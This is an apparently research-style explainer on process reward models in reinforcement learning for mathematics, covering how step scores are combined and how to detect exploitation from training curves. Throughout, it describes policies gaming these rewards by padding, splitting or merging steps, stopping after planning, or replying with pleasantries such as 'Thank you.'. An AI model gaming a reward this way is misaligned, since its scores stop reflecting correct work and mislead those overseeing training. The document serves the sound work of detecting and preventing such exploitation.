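# Detecting exploitation of process reward models from training dynamics in mathematical reasoning

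## How process rewards are used in training, and what counts as exploiting them

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model adapted to score a written solution one step at a time. Given a mathematics problem and the steps so far, it outputs a number that rates the quality of the latest step. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole solution. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of many finished solutions and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. During this training, a second language model, called the policy, writes solutions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely.

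Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a PRM that is good at choosing among finished solutions can still do harm as a training reward. Training changes which solutions the policy writes, moving it toward whatever the PRM scores too highly. The scores can then rise while the policy solves no more problems than before, which researchers call reward hacking, or exploitation of the reward model. Most of the published evidence on this comes from policies of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards, and it is unclear how far the evidence applies to larger models.

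### One training step

Training repeats one cycle several hundred times. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 64 problems per cycle. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words).

An ordinary program called a parser then splits each solution into steps. Cheng and colleagues split at double line breaks, while other teams look for special tokens or enforce a strict output format. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. These methods treat any text between two breaks as a step, without testing whether it is a step of reasoning, and the policy produces the breaks.

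Next, the PRM scores each step using only the problem and the solution up to that point. The training code assigns that score to the step's last token and zero to every other token.

The scores for one solution must then be combined into a single number, the process score. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and read the product as the probability that every step is correct. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score for a PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success, and the minimum score for one that locates the first error. Reinforcement learning usually sums the scores. The choice of method determines which kinds of padding or omission raise the process score.

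Many runs add a success reward, which the policy earns when its final answer matches the known one. The objective that Gao and colleagues start from has this form:

$$\alpha \sum_k r_k \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{Correct} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, and "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term, explained below, penalizes drift. The weights are 1 for the step scores, 5 for the success reward and 0.1 for the penalty. If the step scores are simply added up, six steps that score close to 1 earn more reward than a right answer.

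The algorithm uses these rewards to compute an advantage, which is how much better a solution or step did than some baseline. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

The two dominant algorithms in this literature, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), differ mainly in the baseline. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also removes the incentive to shift a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps that limit but drops the value model. Its baseline is the average reward of several solutions to the same problem, and it divides each reward's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the rewards. Both algorithms usually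 include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning.

GRPO compares each solution only with other solutions to the same problem, so it tends to need more samples per problem than PPO does, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 solutions per problem. Cheng and colleagues sample only eight, using a close relative of GRPO that compares each solution with the other seven.

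The *DeepSeekMath* rule turns step scores into advantages, as an invented example shows. Suppose the policy writes two solutions. The first has three steps, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the second has one step, with a score of 0.3. The mean of the four scores is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalised scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A step's advantage is the sum of its own normalised score and those of all later steps in the same solution. The advantages are therefore +1, 0 and −1 for the first solution and −1 for the second. The first two steps of the first solution have the same score, but the update strengthens only the first of them, because the scores of later steps count as much towards a step's advantage as its own score does.

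Now suppose that all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong. With the success reward alone, they all earn zero, so none scores above the average and the policy learns nothing from that problem. With a PRM, the eight scores will differ, and the update will favour the wrong solution that scored best. This is a large part of the appeal of process rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way to learn from intermediate feedback when right answers are rare. It also leaves room for exploitation, because on such problems the PRM supplies the whole signal and nothing corrects its errors.

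### Where the scores come from

Most of the PRMs in these experiments are discriminative, which means that they output a number for each step directly. A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step in words and then gives a verdict. Its score is often the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as against "no" when it reaches that verdict. The written critique gives a human reader something to check, though *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that it typically costs more to train or run. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) lists reward hacking among the common weaknesses of discriminative PRMs. Cheng and colleagues hope that generative ones will resist it better, but they leave the test to future work. (Zheng and colleagues describe a further type, the implicit PRM, which derives step scores from weaker evidence such as whether the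 final answer was right.)

An ordinary PRM learns from steps labelled by people or through sampling. The standard human-labelled dataset is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading or were technically valid but poor suggestions. Lightman and colleagues used no labels beyond the first wrong step of a solution, so a PRM trained their way is not directly trained to score text that follows an error.

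Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. Take a solution and stop it after the step that needs a label.
2. Have a language model finish the solution from there eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the known answer.

The soft label is the fraction of continuations that get the answer right, and the hard label is 1 if any does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels, and Gao and colleagues did the same with their own eight continuations.

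Under these labels, a step can score well without being correct or useful. A mistaken step gets a hard label of 1 if even one continuation from it reaches the right answer. An empty remark such as "let us think carefully" will usually get a 1 too, because a model that could solve the problem before the remark can generally still solve it afterwards. Human labellers can mark such a remark neutral, but anyone who trains a two-way classifier on their labels must then count neutral as good or bad. A PRM can therefore match its labels perfectly and still give high scores to steps that contribute nothing to the solution.

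The labels also become outdated, because they describe solutions from particular models and reinforcement learning keeps changing the kind of solution that the PRM has to score. *DeepSeekMath* explored addressing this by continually retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output, with a tenth of the older data mixed in.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation is a rise in the process score caused by behaviour that does not make solutions more correct. It involves no intention by the model, because the training update reinforces whatever scored above the baseline, which is sometimes filler.

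A PRM that scores some wrong solutions highly has not yet been exploited, because the definition requires training to make such solutions more common. All PRMs make these errors to some extent. Lightman and colleagues searched for these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions because each contains at least one step that the PRM has scored wrongly. To guard against such errors, *H²R* (2026), a training method that mixes an answer check with a process score, gives wrong answers no reward. When its developers removed that rule, 34.2% of incorrect responses got a high process score.

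Whether a behaviour counts as exploitation also depends on its effect on correctness, however odd it looks. Cheng and colleagues point out that a policy may improve by picking up a high-scoring habit, such as backtracking or verification. When a solution is full of "let me check that again", the policy might be padding or might be catching errors, and the look of the text is not enough to tell which.

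Correctness is hard to measure directly, so the practical measure is held-out accuracy, the share of problems kept out of training for which the policy's final answer is right. Tiwari and colleagues also base their criterion on accuracy. Training a policy to maximise PRM reward should improve its true accuracy, and a PRM fails the test if the two diverge. Their own runs failed it, with PRM rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%. But a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning, so a policy that replaced lucky guesses with sound derivations would deserve a higher process score even if its accuracy didn't rise. This seems unlikely to explain a large and lasting gap between reward and accuracy, but it is a fair reason not to read much into a small one.

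Exploitation can account for only part of the reward gain in a training run. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in their experiments to stylistic shortcuts, so the useful question is often how much of a rise in reward comes from exploitation.

Some other failures resemble exploitation and call for different repairs.

An unstable optimiser can also cause faults in training. Cheng and colleagues trained with the same kind of reward under four ways of computing the advantage, and one produced a spike in the training curves at around step 220. Because the fault depended on the update rule, replacing the PRM would be the wrong fix.

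The effects of a faulty answer checker are harder to distinguish from PRM exploitation, because in both cases the policy receives reward it should not. But here the reward comes from the program that compares final answers, so a better PRM may not prevent the problem. Cheng and colleagues traced one sudden collapse to long, repetitive responses that their checker had accepted as correct. This failure is especially easy to miss if the same checker also computes held-out accuracy, because the accuracy measurement then has the same fault as the reward.

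In ordinary overfitting, the policy gets better at the training problems and at little else. Its solutions to those problems are correct, so the PRM's high scores are accurate. Held-out accuracy stalls under both overfitting and exploitation, but accuracy on the training problems distinguishes the two, because it rises with overfitting. This comparison works only if the held-out problems are new to the policy. Gao and colleagues checked that none of their test questions appeared in the training set.

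### Why the training reward cannot settle the question

The process score is the first thing anyone watching a run sees, but it is close to useless for detecting exploitation because the algorithm is designed to raise it. A rising score is supposed to mean that the policy is solving more problems. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, training on step rewards did raise one 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on a set of school-level problems. But in a run by Cheng and colleagues, the score rose at around step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The score's level is no more informative than its direction, because a sum of step scores and a minimum are on different scales, as are the outputs of two PRMs trained for different purposes.

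Evidence of exploitation has to come from quantities that the reward formula does not directly increase. The most direct is accuracy, on held-out problems where possible. Cheng and colleagues logged the answer check even in runs that trained on the PRM alone, and without that record the fall at training step 270 would have been much harder to see. The number of steps per solution is also useful because, depending on the formula, a policy can raise its reward by adding and splitting steps or by putting everything into one. Response length is best read alongside the share of responses cut off at the length limit and a measure of how much the text repeats itself. Finally, someone has to read the content of the steps.

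Only accuracy measures correctness. The other three describe behaviour, and all of them can change as a policy learns to reason at greater length. They need no answer key, so they can still be used on problems whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

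## Predicting from the reward formula which exploits will pay

Anyone who knows the reward formula can predict before the run starts which of these curves is likely to move, and in which direction. A policy can add, split, merge, or delete steps in a solution without improving its mathematics. The formula can be used to calculate the reward before and after each of these edits. If the reward goes up, training will reinforce the edit whenever the policy produces it.

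The reward formula can predict which exploits training will favor but not when the policy will adopt them, because an update can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. For example, a policy that has always put line breaks between its steps may go a long time without writing a solution that has none.

The success reward also affects some edits more than others. Padding a finished solution doesn't change the final answer, so the policy can still receive both rewards. Deleting the calculation usually loses the right answer. When a right answer earns a reward of 5, as in Gao and colleagues, a deletion that adds 0.4 to the process score raises the expected total reward only if the chance of a right answer was below 8%. Deletion should therefore appear first on the hardest problems.

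### Adding up the step scores

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, any step that scores above zero increases it, however poor the step is. Gao and colleagues show a policy's solution to a question about a number sequence. Five ordinary-looking steps score between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later, the solution contains one-word "steps" such as "ready" and "nothing", which score 0.12 and 0.13. The PRM rates these steps as bad, but at 0.13 each, 39 of them add 5.07 to the reward, more than a right answer does. The total for this solution was 146.42. No step can score above 1, so the solution must have had at least 140 steps.

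Splitting a step raises the total reward more than adding filler does. If a step that scores 0.9 becomes two steps that each score 0.9, the total rises by 0.9, about seven times the gain from a filler word. Splitting also takes little more than an extra line break, so steps will probably get finer and finer before nonsense appears in the text.

The KL penalty limits padding only weakly. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a filler step that earns a reward of 0.13 raises the net reward until the policy is about 3.7 times as likely as the reference model to produce it (a log ratio of 1.3). Language models also tend to continue repetitions, so once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the reference model gives it a high probability too, and the next copy adds almost nothing to the penalty.

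All this assumes that scores are positive. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained gives negative scores to steps it considers wrong, so summing the scores can reward a response for leaving steps out. They show a nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. The step scores, calculated from the advantages they print, are 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, which add up to 2.54. The three planning steps add up to 2.71, so a response that stopped after planning would have received a higher reward than the full attempt. Cheng and colleagues saw policies learn to do this and call it "only thinking, not solving". The number of steps could rise or fall, because extra planning adds steps while abandoned calculations remove them.

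Some reward formulas are meant to remove the incentive to add steps. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* merges consecutive steps with the same verdict into one "thought" and gives each thought a single reward, so ten correct steps in a row earn no more than one. A policy could still gain reward by making a mistake and correcting it, because the mistake splits one correct thought into two. To prevent this, the penalty for the wrong thought has to be at least as large as the reward for the extra correct one.

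*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead rewards five fixed milestones in the solution of a single competition problem, so padding cannot create a sixth. To discourage early stopping, the paper weights the milestones at 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 rather than a flat 0.15 each. The first three then earn a total of 0.20 instead of 0.45. Halting never raises the reward under either scheme, but the rising weights make it more worthwhile to attempt the later milestones.

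### Averages and fractions

Dividing the total step score by the number of steps removes the reward for quantity alone. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a method by Zou and colleagues that mixes the average step score with a reward for a correct answer. An extra step increases the reward only if it scores above the solution's current average. A filler word that scores 0.13 would lower the average, so training would not encourage it. Training would still encourage steps that are very easy to get right, such as restating the question or doing trivial arithmetic, so the padding will probably look like respectable mathematics.

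Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a formula of this type with a generative PRM that marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution:

$$0.4\cdot\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\cdot y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct, and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. For a solution with three correct steps and one wrong one, the first term is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into nine and keeps the wrong one, the term rises to 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36. Deleting the wrong step instead would raise the term to 0.40.

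GRPO's normalisation can give a gain of 0.06 from splitting steps as much weight as the 0.6 for the verdict. Rahman and colleagues sample 16 solutions per problem. Suppose all 16 get the verdict no, 15 of them earn 0.30, and the one with split steps earns 0.36. The split solution then has an advantage of about 3.9. It would have the same advantage if it were the only one to get a yes and the step terms were equal, because a solution that outscores 15 tied ones always gets about 3.9, whatever the size of its lead.

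When the reward is the fraction of steps that are correct, splitting steps doesn't raise it if every step is already correct. The formula therefore predicts that step counts will rise first in solutions that contain an error, so plotting them separately for right and wrong answers is worthwhile. The policy may well carry the habit over from failed problems to the others. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) scores the proportion of steps that match a reference solution and warns that the policy may overproduce steps. Here too, extra matching steps raise the proportion only if some other step fails to match.

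*SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies several terms together so that length cannot offset quality. One term falls as the fraction of steps with a given fault rises. Another, $1/(1+\alpha \ln(N+1))$, falls slowly as the solution grows. If $\alpha$ is too small, a model can still increase the product by splitting correct work into more steps, which lowers the fraction that are faulty. Suppose $N$ is the number of steps, the fault term is one minus the fraction of wrong steps, and the remaining terms are fixed. With an invented $\alpha$ of 0.1, going from one error in four steps to one in ten raises the product from 0.65 to 0.73. The length penalty is strong enough to prevent this gain only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.43.

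Two other formulas in Rahman and colleagues do not count steps. One uses only the PRM's final verdict, so adding or merging steps matters only if it changes that verdict. Exploits of this formula have to work through the content of the text. The other, Selective Advantage, starts from the same verdict but updates steps marked correct only when the solution did better than its group, and steps marked incorrect only when it did worse. An error that the PRM misses is therefore not penalized. Long solutions are harder to mark, so extra steps can help by hiding mistakes. Rahman and colleagues give roughly this explanation for the inflation they saw with Selective Advantage.

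### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues let the worst step determine the value of the whole response. If step $w$ has the lowest score, then every step up to and including $w$ gets that score as its return, and every step after $w$ gets zero. They implement this by reweighting the scores before adding them up:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The lowest scores get the largest weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps any reward, and the total equals the minimum. For the nine-step response above, the minimum is −0.70, and the reweighted total is −0.14 at $T = 1$ and −0.66 at $T = 0.1$, the temperature used in the main runs.

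Adding a step cannot raise a true minimum and may lower it. But the reweighted total is a weighted average, so padding can still raise it a little at any temperature above zero. For example, at a temperature of 0.1, two steps with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a total of 0.83, and ten more steps at 0.9 raise it to 0.88. Padding can never raise the total above the best step's score, so it should be a minor concern here.

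Deletion is the larger concern. Leaving baselines aside, as Cheng and colleagues do in this example, the min form lowers the probability of every step in the nine-step response, including the three planning steps that the sum had strengthened. This improves credit assignment within that response, but if the policy ever samples a response containing only the three planning steps, the min form rewards it more strongly than the sum does. The full attempt has a minimum of −0.70 and the plan alone has a minimum of 0.75, so stopping after the plan gains 1.45 under the min form, compared with 0.17 under the sum.

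The same logic, taken further, favours a response with a single unobjectionable sentence. The PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues report replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", as well as empty ones. They consider this exploit unavoidable when a discriminative PRM is the only source of reward.

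### Baselines that count steps

Two responses can have equal rewards and still get different advantages, if the algorithm subtracts something once for every step. Cheng and colleagues tried a baseline of this kind. It takes the average reward per step in the other responses to the same problem and subtracts it from each step's reward. Writing $R$ for a response's total reward, $n$ for its number of steps and $b$ for the baseline, the advantage at the first step is

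$$R - n\,b$$

(Their printed sum runs over tokens. Only a subtraction once per step fits what they observed, which was a policy that wrote a single enormous step.)

Suppose the other responses each earn a total reward of 0.6 over three steps, so that $b$ is 0.2. A new response that also earns 0.6 gets an advantage of +0.4 if it has one step, 0 if it has three and −0.6 if it has six. Merging steps therefore raises the advantage even if the mathematics stays the same.

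This baseline penalises responses with more steps, as Cheng and colleagues say, but only when the average reward is positive. If the other responses each total −0.6 over three steps, $b$ is −0.2. A new response that also totals −0.6 then gets −0.4 after baseline subtraction if it has one step and +0.6 if it has six, so the policy gains by splitting its responses into more steps. Their PRM does give negative scores, so the incentive can reverse during a run. The baseline favours more steps while most responses contain a bad step, and fewer once the policy has improved. An early rise in the step count followed by a collapse would fit this formula, although they do not report that sequence. Their final method subtracts a baseline computed over token positions and divided by the maximum response length, so it no longer depends on the number of steps.

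The same fault is harder to spot in the formula that Rahman and colleagues call Global Step-Reward, which they took from Zha and colleagues. Each correct step earns $1/K$ and each incorrect step $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. Every fully correct solution therefore earns a total of 1, so the formula looks neutral to the number of steps. The algorithm then pools the step rewards from all solutions to the problem and normalises them together.

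If one solution has a single step and another has four, and all the steps are correct, the five rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalized reward is (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2 for the single step and (0.25 − 0.4)/0.3 = −0.5 for each of the four. A step's advantage is the sum of its own normalized reward and those of later steps, so the first of the four has an advantage of −2. This part has a weight of 0.2 in the full advantage, and the verdict has a weight of 0.8. But if the verdict is yes for both solutions, the verdict part is zero for both, and the full advantage is +0.4 for the single step and −0.4 for the first of the four. If all five steps are wrong, every sign flips and the update favors the four-step solution.

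The *DeepSeekMath* rule in the previous section pools raw step scores in the same way, without dividing by $K$. It rewards an extra step if that step scores above the average step in the group, so it still rewards easy, high-scoring steps but not one-word filler.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the summed reward. The first, Clip (reward clipping), subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and caps the result at zero:

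$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Steps that score 0.9 and 0.6 each get a reward of 0, a step that scores 0.3 gets −0.2, and a filler word that scores 0.13 gets −0.37. The total cannot exceed zero however many steps there are, so adding or splitting steps cannot increase the reward.

The exploits that Clip still allows have to be inferred from its formula. A policy can gain by removing any step that scores below the threshold, or by merging it into a higher-scoring one. An empty response has no steps below the threshold, so it receives no penalty. Only the success reward favours a real attempt over an empty response, and it makes no difference on problems that the policy never solves. Clip doesn't penalise steps above the threshold either, so it does not discourage high-scoring padding that the policy has already learned. If the threshold is too low (0.1, say), one-word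 filler also escapes the penalty.

The second change, Delta, replaces each step's score with the difference between it and the next one. In a solution with $K$ steps, the last step gets no process reward, because the success reward already covers it:

$$d_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

When these are added up, everything cancels except the first score:

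$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 get rewards of 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which total 0.9, the first step's score. The rewards from the second step onward total 0.6, the second step's score. For every step except the last, the process rewards from that step onward add up to its score, whatever steps follow.

Since the total process reward depends only on the first step, a safe opening such as a restatement of the question seems to be enough to earn all of it. Gao and colleagues do not report this weakness.

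The other weakness is that the reward can favour delaying the answer. If a policy is ready to state its answer and does so, the return for that step is the success reward alone. If it first writes "let us check this" and the PRM gives that remark 0.9, the return for the remark is 0.9 plus the same success reward. PPO, which Gao and colleagues use, compares the two choices from the same point in the solution, so it favours the delay. With their weights, an extra step scored at 0.9 raises the expected return unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 18 percentage points. An algorithm that gave each solution a single advantage based on its total would not have this problem. The effect may be too weak to matter in practice, since Gao and colleagues found training with Delta stable.

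They also combine the two, applying Clip first and then Delta. The clipped scores are never positive, so the policy can no longer gain reward by delaying. The remaining incentive is to start with a safe step and avoid steps that might score below the threshold.

### Trying the formula on altered solutions

Derivations like these rely on guesses about how the PRM will score an altered step. A cheap offline test replaces the guesses with measurements. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and padded it in three ways:

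- They appended nonsense steps such as "Step done." and "Step end."
- They repeated a step from the middle of the solution.
- They repeated the last sentence, which states the answer.

They then computed the full return of each padded version and subtracted the return of the original. A positive difference means padding increases the return. When the scores were simply summed, adding nonsense steps and repeating middle steps both produced very large positive differences. Clip and Delta kept the returns bounded in both tests, and with Clip the return fell as repetition increased.

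Two older remedies did less well. One of them, length normalisation, divides each step's score by the number of steps, which turns the sum into an average. It failed when the last sentence was repeated enough times. The averaging rule above may explain this, because a bare statement of the right answer probably scores higher than the average step, and nonsense lower.

A length penalty failed all three tests. Gao and colleagues describe it as a constant penalty for each step, but their printed formula subtracts $k \cdot c$ from step $k$, so the penalty grows along the solution. A constant penalty has to exceed 0.20 to stop the filler they observed, and at just above 0.20, repeating a step that scores 0.9 would still increase the total reward. A growing penalty eventually outweighs the reward for any added step. With $c$ at 0.01, filler that scores 0.13 stops increasing the total reward at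 step 13, and a repeated step that scores 0.9 stops doing so at step 90.

All three tests add text, so a formula that rewards merging or deleting steps, such as the minimum or the $1/K$ reward, would pass all of them. A fuller set would also join all the steps into one, remove the lowest-scoring step, cut the solution off after its opening, and replace the whole solution with a pleasantry. The tests should compare advantages computed over a realistic group of solutions, because the $1/K$ reward looks harmless before normalisation.

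### Testing the PRM itself

Whether an exploit earns reward also depends on what the PRM fails to detect. Tiwari and colleagues tested two open 7-billion-parameter PRMs by editing solutions and measuring the change in reward. They started from ProcessBench, a benchmark of model-written solutions in which human experts have marked the first error, and used GPT-4o to make and check thousands of edited versions. When an edit changed the reward by more than 0.5, they inspected the original and edited solutions by hand.

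Four of the eight edits keep the meaning, so the reward should stay the same. The other four break the link between question and solution or insert an error, so the reward should drop sharply. One of these changes the question so that Jeff's work is 8 miles away, while the solution still uses 3. Another inserts an unfounded assumption in the middle of a step. The mean changes in reward were as follows.

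| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption in a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording don't affect the reward from either PRM. False assumptions also have little effect on Skywork's reward, which suggests that a policy trained on it could make unsupported claims and lose little reward. Removing the question hardly changes Qwen's reward. A PRM like that may give high scores to text unrelated to the problem. Combining it with a formula that rewards deletion would be risky, because the easiest way to get a high minimum would then be to write a reply that doesn't attempt the problem.

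The results for unrelated questions are less clear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with a typical drop of about 0.8, and that Qwen mostly misses it, but their averages suggest the opposite. That evidence is a poor basis for choosing between the two PRMs, so a team that depends on this property should run the test on its own solutions.

A good result on the rewording tests is weak evidence of safety. The edits change the words inside steps but not the division into steps, so they don't test the effect of splitting. A PRM whose scores don't depend on wording may well give each half of a split step the same score as the whole, so splitting would raise the total reward when step scores are summed. The edits are also arbitrary, whereas training favors whatever scores best. The stylistic shortcuts that Tiwari and colleagues found in training came from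 a policy trained on a smaller Skywork model.

### Predicted exploits and curves

These predictions assume that the policy finds the exploit and that the success reward is absent or too weak to prevent it. The entries for Clip and Delta are inferences from the formulas.

| Formula | Predicted exploit | Predicted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, all scores positive | Splitting steps and adding filler | Process score, step count and length rise together until responses reach the length limit |
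| Sum, wrong steps negative | Planning without calculating | Process score rises while fewer responses reach an answer; step count may go either way |
| Average score, or fraction of correct steps | Splitting correct steps and adding easy ones | Step count rises, first in solutions with an error; process score levels off at a ceiling |
| Minimum | Deleting weak steps, down to an empty or irrelevant reply | Step count and length fall; process score rises to near its maximum |
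| Per-step baseline, or $1/K$ with pooled normalisation | Merging when the mean step reward is positive, splitting when it is negative | Step count falls to one while the length of each step grows, possibly after an early rise |
| Clip | Deleting or merging steps below the threshold | Process score climbs to zero and stops; step count falls, first on unsolved problems |
| Delta | A safe first step; with PPO, putting off the answer | First-step score approaches 1; step count may creep up |
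| Clip, then Delta | A safe first step and fewer risky ones | Process score climbs to zero and stops; little change in step count |
| Final verdict only | Text that misleads the PRM about the whole solution | Process score rises with no particular change in step count |

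## Comparing the process score with held-out accuracy

The most direct way to check whether a policy has adopted one of these exploits is to compare its process score with its held-out accuracy. The comparison is easy to set up, but small test sets make it noisy, and accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to the PRM.

### Recording both curves

Logging the answer check takes almost no extra compute, because the policy has already written the solutions. Cheng and colleagues logged it even in their PRM-only runs. Their setup yields 512 checked solutions per training step, eight for each of 64 problems. The share of right answers varies from step to step because each step uses different problems. At 50% accuracy, its standard error (the typical size of the random error) is between 2.2 and 6.3 percentage points, depending on how often the eight solutions to a problem are right or wrong together.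 Averaging over ten steps reduces this to between 0.7 and 2.0 points.

These are training problems, though. With about 8,000 problems and 64 per step, the policy has trained on all of them by step 125 and goes through the set four times in a 500-step run. Measuring held-out accuracy requires a separate test set, whose problems should be absent from the reinforcement learning data and the base model's training text, and should not be used to choose which checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) to keep. That last condition is easy to break. Cheng and colleagues report the scores of the best checkpoint from each run, and if they chose it using the same benchmarks, the scores are somewhat too high.

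A workable procedure has four parts:

1. Before training, set aside several hundred problems with known answers. The untrained policy should solve a middling share of them, so that accuracy has room to move both ways.
2. Every ten training steps, have the policy solve them all, with the same prompt and sampling settings each time.
3. For each solution, record whether the answer is right and what process score the training formula gives it.
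4. Plot both averages against the training step.

Measuring the process score and accuracy on the same solutions makes it easier to tell whether a gap between them is due to ordinary overfitting. When the process score comes from training problems and accuracy from test problems, overfitting could explain the gap. It is a poor explanation if the process score rises on the test problems while accuracy on them does not.

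The process score and held-out accuracy usually have different units, so only the directions of their curves are comparable. The exception is a PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success. For such a PRM, an average last-step score of 0.8 is a prediction that about 80% of the answers are right, and subtracting the actual accuracy gives the prediction error.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a ten-step evaluation interval for most of their runs in *PAPO*. A much longer interval can miss the whole event. Cheng and colleagues saved checkpoints every 50 steps, but one of their reward formulas had wrecked the policy by step 25. In a setup like theirs, solving 500 test problems every ten steps adds about 10% to the number of solutions the policy has to write.

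### Does the score still rank right answers first?

The average process score and held-out accuracy may not show whether individual right solutions score higher than wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution has a higher process score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 1 when every right solution outscores every wrong one and 0.5 when the process score is unrelated to correctness.

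Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem. The two right ones score 0.9 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. A right solution outscores a wrong one in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Later in training, the right ones score 0.95 and 0.93 and the wrong ones 0.96 and 0.94. The mean score has risen from 0.63 to 0.95 and accuracy is still 50%, but a right solution now outscores a wrong one in only one of the four pairings. Training on these PRM scores therefore pushes the policy toward the wrong solutions.

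The AUC should compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Easy problems tend to produce both high scores and right answers, so an AUC computed across problems can be high even when the PRM cannot distinguish right from wrong solutions to a given problem. Comparisons within a problem are the ones that matter because GRPO learns from them. They require sampling several solutions to each test problem and leaving out problems where all the solutions are right or all are wrong.

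AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike the raw process score, it can be compared across reward formulas and PRMs. However, if a policy raises all the scores together by adding the same padding to every solution, the AUC doesn't change. The AUC can also fall during genuine learning, because a better policy's remaining mistakes are often subtler. It is noisy when there are few right or few wrong solutions. If the true AUC is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.03 with 400 right and 100 wrong solutions, but about 0.13 with 6 right and 24 wrong.

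None of the training studies by Cheng et al., Tiwari et al., Rahman et al. or Tan et al. appears to report this figure at each checkpoint, so it is unknown how early it would give warning.

### How large a change has to be

With one answer per problem, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of accuracy is 1.8 points at 80% accuracy on 500 problems, and 7.3 points at 20% accuracy on the 30 problems of one year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). When two checkpoints are compared, both accuracies have this error, so if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large. By the usual convention, a change is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference.

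| Problems | Accuracy | Standard error | Standard error of a difference | Smallest clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 50% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 20% | 7.3 | 10.3 | 20.2 |

On the 30 AIME problems, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy would have to lose essentially all six of its correct answers before the drop stood out from noise. Even on 500 problems, a true drop of exactly 5 points crosses the 5-point threshold only about half the time. The true drop must be about 7 points for a monitor to catch it four times out of five.

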